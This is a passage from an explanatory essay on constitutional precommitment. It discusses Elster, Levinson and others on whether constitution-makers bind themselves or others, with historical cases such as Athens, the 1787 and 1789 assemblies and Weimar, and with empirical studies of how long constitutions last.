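Stoljar doubts that judges can simply report what a community believes. To apply a commitment to equality to a language law, they have to ask which understanding of equality has the best justification, which requires their own moral reasoning. She doesn't think this makes their decisions merely subjective, but it does bring back the independent judgment that Waldron objected to.

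Stoljar also argues that some of the failings Waluchow treats as inauthenticity are moral ones. Drink and fear interfere with reasoning, but indifference need not. A majority in Demos might understand exactly what the ban would do to the Venusians and not care. To call that wish inauthentic, Waluchow would have to say that people govern themselves only when their values are decent enough. Stoljar thinks this view is defensible, but Waluchow wanted an account of democracy that relied on fair procedure alone, because that is the only kind his critics accept.

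The distinction also gives little protection where prejudice is part of a community's settled beliefs. Waluchow defines a community's constitutional morality as the principles that explain its actual laws, even if better principles are available. His example is early twentieth-century South African law, much of which presupposed racist beliefs. A majority that held those beliefs consistently could have banned a minority's language without contradicting itself.

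*Binding the Self* (2023), an article about asking someone else to hold you to an earlier decision, proposes a similar test for individuals. A person's earlier instruction has authority only if it expresses the values she still holds better than her present wishes do. Under this test, the friends can keep the drunk man's car keys. But Bridget's friend would have to return her keys if Bridget's values had really changed, and the friend might find it hard to tell whether they had.

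### Citizens who never agreed

Even a community with clear commitments has members who don't share them. The law professor Donald Dripps wrote about this difficulty in *Precommitment, Prohibition, and the Problem of Dissent* (1993). The prohibition of alcohol is a good case for examining it because it involves actual drink, rather than drunkenness as a metaphor. In 1919 the United States ratified a constitutional amendment that banned making, selling and transporting intoxicating liquor. Repealing the ban took another amendment, in 1933.

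Suppose a hundred people vote on such a ban. Twenty-five drink too much and want help to stop. Forty-two don't drink and want other people to stop. The other thirty-three drink moderately and want to continue. The ban passes with sixty-seven votes, just over two-thirds, but only the twenty-five heavy drinkers have bound themselves. The abstainers have given up nothing they wanted, and the moderate drinkers have lost something against their will. Such a supermajority shows broad support for the ban, but it doesn't make the ban self-imposed for those who voted against it.

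Schelling's question about whether a majority may outlaw cigarettes to discipline itself raises the same difficulty. Often a rule can bind only the willing, as when some casinos keep lists of gamblers who have asked to be turned away but still admit everyone else. The majority could reply that drinkers also harm their families and neighbours. That may be a good reason for a ban, but it is the ordinary one of protecting others, which doesn't depend on anyone binding himself.

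Constitutional rules about voting or imprisonment can't apply only to volunteers. Kis argues that someone outvoted on such a rule has reason to accept the result as her community's decision if the procedure was at least as reliable as any practical alternative, because using it is evidence that the community is trying in good faith to treat her as an equal. The moderate drinker, however, can ask why the community needs a common decision about his evening glass of wine.

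Rothwell (2025) rejects an assumption she finds on both sides of the debate, that a commitment is real only if the person who has it chose it. She argues that people acquire commitments from the natural and social world, whether they want them or not, and then choose whether to fulfil, break or undo them. On this view, a constitution can commit people who never agreed to it. Rothwell accepts that this is undemocratic and says it is what a constitution is for.

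Rothwell's argument answers the objection that an unchosen commitment is a contradiction in terms. It is a weaker answer to the moderate drinker, who can agree that the ban is now among his commitments and still ask what right his neighbours had to impose it on him. Rothwell leaves room for that question, since she allows that choice may still matter to whether a government is good.

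## Who binds whom, and whether the bonds hold

Elster came to think that much of constitution-making consists of binding others, as when neighbours imposed prohibition on the moderate drinker. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound*, he credits this change of mind to the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who had commented on Elster's earlier book: "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster calls the remark too stark, but more accurate than the idea that constitution-makers are mainly binding themselves. He points out that even Ulysses constrained others as well as himself, by putting wax in his rowers' ears.

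If Seip is right, Peter isn't restraining himself. The comparison also works only if framers are calm when they write the constitution and its rules still hold when passions rise.

### The majority that expects to lose

In *Ulises revisitado*, an essay published in Spanish translation, Elster gives an example of a rule that looks like self-binding but isn't. Suppose 51 of the 100 members of an assembly writing a constitution want to protect property and expect to lose their majority soon. If they pass an ordinary law, the next majority will repeal it. So they use their 51 votes to put the rule in the constitution and require 67 votes to change it. A generation later, 60 of 100 members want to repeal the rule but fall seven votes short. The defenders of property can keep it as long as they hold 34 seats.

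Suppose 51 of 100 framers adopt a constitution that takes away nothing they expect to want, without the agreement of the other 49. Elster thinks one can call this self-binding only by accepting the view of Emmanuel Sieyès, a leading theorist of the French Revolution, that a majority's opinion becomes the general will as soon as the majority has spoken. The French assembly of 1789 took that view seriously enough to keep no record of how many members voted each way. Where few people have the vote, a majority of the framers may not even represent a majority of the population.

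Sánchez-Cuenca (1997), in *Institutional commitments and democracy*, offers a way to tell whether a constitutional rule restrains the people who made it. A religious government that writes Sunday closing into the constitution restrains shopkeepers and later governments, but it loses no option it wanted for itself. A government that writes in a ban on subsidies to public enterprises does restrain itself, because it will be under pressure to rescue those firms and has given up the option to do so.

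Real constitutions contain both rules that bind others and rules that bind the people who wrote them. The French constitution of 1791 forbade the king to bring troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its consent. Louis XVI had threatened the assembly with troops two years earlier, and he had no part in writing the clause. The Czech parliament of 1992 forbade the government to manage the central bank. Elster counts this as self-binding because the government came from the parliament's own majority.

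A rule's form doesn't always reveal whether its makers were binding themselves or others. In *Ulises revisitado*, Elster calls the powerful constitutional court that Hungary created in 1989–90 an explicit act of self-binding. In a later paper, *The Political Psychology of Constitution-Making*, he explains it differently. Communist leaders insisted on a strong court as protection in case they lost the first free elections. They expected a new parliament to pass harsh laws against them and the court to strike those laws down, and both happened. On this account, the Communists were binding the people they expected to replace them.

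Elster found better cases of self-binding in ancient Athens. Its assembly was open to every adult male citizen, so the men who made a rule were largely the men it restrained. In 431 BC, at the start of a long war with Sparta, the assembly set aside a thousand talents of silver and decreed death for anyone who proposed to spend it, except to fight off a naval attack on the city. According to the historian Thucydides, the reserve lasted until 412, when Chios, an important ally, revolted, and the alarmed Athenians cancelled the penalty and voted to use the money. The rule had restrained the assembly only until the assembly wanted to lift it, though the decision may have been right, since Athens had recently lost a great fleet in Sicily and needed ships.

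Athens also had a procedure for prosecuting anyone who made an unlawful proposal, but it failed in 406 BC, when the assembly was angry. After a naval victory that year, the assembly wanted to condemn its generals in a single vote for leaving shipwrecked sailors to drown. Xenophon reports that when some citizens invoked the procedure, the crowd shouted that it was monstrous to stop the people from doing what they wished. The objectors gave way under threats, and the Athenians executed six generals and later regretted it. A few years afterwards, they transferred the power to make permanent laws from the assembly to panels of sworn citizens. This is close to the comparison with Peter, because the Athenians had behaved badly in a passion, knew it, and restricted themselves afterwards.

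### Philadelphia and Paris

The American convention at Philadelphia in 1787 and the French assembly of 1789–91 both talked constantly about restraining passion, mostly other people's. Many of the Americans wanted a senate and a presidential veto to check popular majorities that might print paper money or cancel debts. One historian whom Elster quotes thinks they were defending property against a future majority that would own none.

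But both assemblies also restrained themselves in how they worked. In *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, Elster explains that the Philadelphia delegates met in secret because they feared vanity would stop them from abandoning positions they had taken in public. Madison later said that secrecy left each man free to change his opinion when he heard a better argument. In Paris, the deputies voted in May 1791 to bar themselves from sitting in the next legislature, so that they would have no personal stake in making it powerful. Elster accepts that enthusiasm for self-denial moved many of them, but adds that some acted from malice or hoped to derail the revolution.

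In late July 1789, the Paris assembly had also adopted a delay rule, which required it to discuss any constitutional or legislative proposal on three different days. On the night of 4 August, frightened by peasant revolts and then carried away by enthusiasm, the deputies virtually abolished feudalism in one sitting. Some of them may also have been drunk, since one historian notes that they had come from a good dinner. When a deputy complained two days later that they had broken the rule, others replied that "an élan of patriotism does not need three days" and that such feelings could not change.

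That reply is an example of what psychologists call the hot-cold empathy gap. People feeling a strong emotion can't imagine that it will pass, so a waiting period seems pointless to them exactly when they need it. Nobody outside the assembly could make the deputies wait. Norway's constituent assembly also adopted a rule of order on 12 April 1814 and ignored it on 16 April.

Secrecy and publicity each had drawbacks. The delegates in Philadelphia, who met in secret, reasoned carefully but also made threats. Gunning Bedford of Delaware warned that the small states might find a foreign ally, and Gouverneur Morris answered that if persuasion did not unite the country, the sword would. In Paris, where the public watched, members spoke only of the public good, but many voted against their convictions out of fear. Radicals demanded roll calls and circulated the names of their opponents in the city.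 Elster thinks this fear helped to defeat proposals for a second chamber and an absolute royal veto. Both are common ways to slow a legislature down, so their defeat left later majorities with fewer restraints.

### Framers in a crisis

Brewer said that people generally write constitutions in times free from excitement. Elster's evidence is against him. His 1995 essay lists eight circumstances that lead countries to write constitutions:

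- social or economic crisis
- revolution
- the collapse of a regime
- fear that a regime will collapse
- defeat in war
- reconstruction after war
- the creation of a new state
- liberation from colonial rule

Sweden is his clearest exception. Its constitutional reform between 1969 and 1974 was so routine that one scholar declined to call it constitutional change. Canada, which faced no acute crisis, tried and failed to agree on major changes in 1990 and again in 1992.

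Elster thinks this pattern arises because a new constitution threatens powerful groups that do well under the old one, and in calm times those groups can block it. It takes anger, fear or enthusiasm to overcome them. But those emotions also distort people's beliefs and make them impatient, so the conditions that make a new constitution possible also make it harder to write well.

Fear can reverse quickly, as it did among the drafters of France's 1848 constitution. In Elster's account, the drafting committee's members were afraid of offering the workers too little when they reported in June. Days later the workers of Paris rose, and the army crushed them. By the final report at the end of August, the members were afraid of offering too much. Tocqueville, who sat on the committee, wrote that fear of events outside and the enthusiasm of the moment had deprived it of its freedom of mind.

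Elster also blames haste for a fault in the German constitution of 1919. Article 48 let the president rule by emergency decree but allowed the Reichstag, the elected parliament, to cancel his measures. Article 25 let him dissolve the Reichstag, which was supposed to check him. President Hindenburg did so in July 1930 after it voted to cancel a decree. Elster argues that a calmer assembly might have seen how the two articles would work together. That is plausible, but calm drafters also overlook things, and there was no calmer German assembly in 1919 to compare.

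Passion sometimes produced good constitutions. Norway's framers knew in 1814 that the great powers had promised their country to Sweden. In their enthusiasm they declared independence anyway and adopted what Elster considers the most liberal constitution in Europe. They soon had to accept the Swedish king but kept nearly everything else, and Elster reports that historians agree a sober negotiation would have won them less. The same constitution disgracefully barred Jews from the country and banned Jesuits. Norway had neither, so Elster attributes these clauses to prejudice picked up from the rest of Europe rather than to passion.

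Sober framers can also be selfish. Romania's post-communist constitution presumes that property was acquired legally. Elster thinks former Communists probably wanted the clause to protect their gains. Other framers put their own advantage aside. Germany's Social Democrats wrote votes for women into the 1919 constitution although they expected this to hurt their party. In Czechoslovakia, Václav Havel chose a proportional electoral system that gave his Communist opponents a place in the constituent assembly, even though a majority system would have let his own movement sweep the election.

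In his later paper, Elster therefore reverses the usual comparison. He says framers are more like Peter drunk making laws for Peter sober, though he considers this inaccurate too. He concludes that later generations should find it relatively easy to amend the constitution.

Elster's evidence that framers are themselves drunk, or moved by passion, is stronger for some countries than for others. He chose cases from Europe and North America because he knew them well, so they can't show how often framers in general are drunk. "Crisis" is also a broad word. West Germany's framers worked in 1948–49 under foreign occupation, four years after defeat, and Spain's worked in 1978 with the army and Basque terrorists in the background, but both groups aimed for something close to consensus. Elster also admits that few share his view that panic over a debtors' rebellion in Massachusetts distorted the American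 constitution.

Elster also suggests arrangements that might calm an assembly. It should meet away from the capital and large cities, with no troops nearby. It should not also serve as an ordinary legislature, because its members would be tempted to increase their own power. Committees should meet in private and the full assembly in public, with a time limit so that nobody can win by stalling. If possible, the constitution should take effect only after some years, when the framers can't be sure who will benefit. But Elster doubts that a country in crisis can wait that long. Distance doesn't guarantee calm either, since the German assembly of 1919 met in the small town of Weimar to escape the fighting in Berlin.

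### A mast inside the ship

A person can bind himself by using something outside himself. Elster describes a clinic in Denver where people addicted to cocaine could write a letter confessing their addiction and leave it with the staff. One doctor addressed his to the board that licensed him. If a random test found cocaine, the clinic mailed the letter, and because the clinic held it, the doctor could not stop it by pleading.

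A country has no such clinic. International bodies can put pressure on it, as when the Council of Europe got Romania to drop illiberal clauses from a draft constitution, but the courts, police and armies that enforce a constitution belong to the society it is meant to restrain. In *Parchment and Politics*, Levinson (2011) asks what could take the place of Ulysses's ropes. He points out that the answer people often give, courts or the separation of powers, only moves the question, because it leaves unexplained why these devices should be any more stable than the promises they protect. If a popular president could ignore a limit on his power to wage war, he could presumably also ignore the judge who enforces it.

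The French constitution of 1848 failed to restrain the president. Its framers feared a coup, so they wrote that any president who dissolved the assembly committed high treason and lost his office at once, and that citizens must refuse to obey him. They also required three-quarters of the assembly's votes for an amendment. In July 1851, deputies voted 446 to 278 to begin a revision that could have let President Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte stand again, but this was only 62 per cent, so the proposal failed. He dissolved the assembly by force that December and became emperor a year later. Tocqueville had warned against making amendment so difficult, comparing the French to lunatics whom one should avoid tying up in case the restraint enrages them.

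Levinson's solution is to look for reasons why powerful people might prefer to keep a rule even when it blocks something they want. One is coordination. An officer who receives an illegal order doesn't want to be the only one to refuse, or the only one to obey. If the rule is well known, each officer can predict what the others are likely to do and refuse with less risk. Another is investment. Parties, firms and lobbyists build their careers and organisations around existing institutions and would lose that investment if the institutions changed. A third is mutual insurance, since a governing party that expects to be in opposition one day has reason to tolerate courts that will protect it then.

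These reasons explain much that precommitment can't. They apply more readily to the structure of government than to rights, because few people can tell which side a second chamber will favour in forty years, whereas a majority that wants to silence a minority knows at once that free speech stands in its way. They also depend on expectations, since a party that is confident of never losing power has no reason to insure against losing it.

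The law professor Josh Chafetz replied that Levinson had looked only at material interests. Drawing on Aristotle, he argued that some people keep to a constitution because they feel morally obliged to follow their community's decisions. Seidman (2012), in *Parchment and Obligation*, built on Levinson's work instead. If interests hold the system together, he argued, it would survive even if Americans stopped believing that they must obey commands from more than two centuries ago. His conclusion depends on Chafetz being wrong, because if Chafetz is right, that belief helps hold the system together.

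Passion is a particular problem for Levinson's account. Elster observes that a strong passion can make people ignore everything except what they want at that moment. The threat of future consequences won't deter them while they feel that way. A president in a rage may not care that his party will need the courts in ten years. Coordination and insurance can still work if the judges and officers around him are calm, but not if the whole country shares his rage.

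Elster found little sign that the second chamber cooled passions in three United States Congress votes on war and security, although framers have often defended second chambers on that ground.

| Measure | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf of Tonkin resolution, 1964 | 416–0 | 88–2 |
| Patriot Act, 2001 | 357–66 | 98–1 |
| Authorization of force against Iraq, 2002 | 297–133 | 77–23 |

In 2001 and 2002 the Senate, supposedly the cooler chamber, was more strongly in favour than the House. Three votes are a small sample, though, and a list of laws that passed can't include panics that the Senate quietly stopped.

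Sánchez-Cuenca adds that a commitment is hardest to make when it would be most credible, because whatever makes it difficult to undo also makes it difficult to adopt. In 1985 Congress managed to pass a law to balance the budget by 1991, with automatic cuts if it missed its targets. Congress exempted some large programmes, changed the schedule in 1987, and ran a deficit of $265 billion in the target year.

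For these reasons Elster now ranks the restraint of passion as the least important reason for constitutional precommitment, although it is the most important one for individuals. He ranks stability first because, even when passions are calm, people plan and invest more readily if a small shift in votes can't change the basic rules.

### Counting constitutions

Public Seminar's *The Merits—and Risks—of Constitutional Politics* reports about 900 written constitutions from 220 countries over the last two centuries, or roughly four per country. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton recorded when national constitutions since 1789 began and ended, and estimated how the risk of replacement varied with their design and with events around them. They estimated a constitution's life expectancy at about 19 years, the term Jefferson wanted.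 If the risk were the same every year, an even chance of lasting 19 years would mean about a 1 in 28 chance of ending in any given year. Constitutions tended to last longer when they were easier to amend, were more detailed and had involved more of the country's groups.

This counts against the idea that tighter bonds are safer, and it fits what happened in France in 1851. It is much weaker evidence about passion, because a constitution that lasts nine years may have stopped more panics than one that lasts a century. The dates also don't show whether people replaced a constitution in a frenzy or after long thought. Settled politics may make it easier for a country to agree on a flexible constitution and to keep it.

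In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015), Ginsburg and Melton asked whether hard amendment procedures reduce amendment. They compared how demanding the procedures in national constitutions were with how often countries amended them. The formal procedure predicted this poorly. A better predictor was how often the country had amended its previous constitution, which they took as a sign of its "amendment culture", or its general attitude to changing the text. The same two-thirds rule may therefore restrain some countries much more than others.

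That finding weakens the simple picture in which a 67-vote requirement stops a majority of 60. But amendment rates include only proposals that pass, while a rule against passion works by making proposals fail or discouraging people from making them. Two countries could amend equally often even if one passed only considered changes and the other also passed changes made in panic. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know which proposals came from a temporary emotion and whether people still wanted them a year later.

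*Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016), by the legal scholars Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg, compares what constitutions promised on six political rights with how governments behaved in 186 countries. Including the right to form political parties or trade unions in a constitution was associated with better treatment, but including rights that people exercise alone, such as free expression, was not. They argue that this is because parties and unions have members, money and a reason to fight when a government attacks them, while a lone speaker usually has none of these.

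A party or union can act as Ulysses's crew did, but unlike the sailors, it has its own interest in keeping the rope tied. Such a group might stay calm, or at least self-interested, when the rest of the country is frightened. The study can't show that it does, because it compares general levels of respect for rights and doesn't separate weeks of panic from ordinary repression. A government that calmly breaks up unions for decades, as policy, affects the results at least as much as one that does so out of fear.
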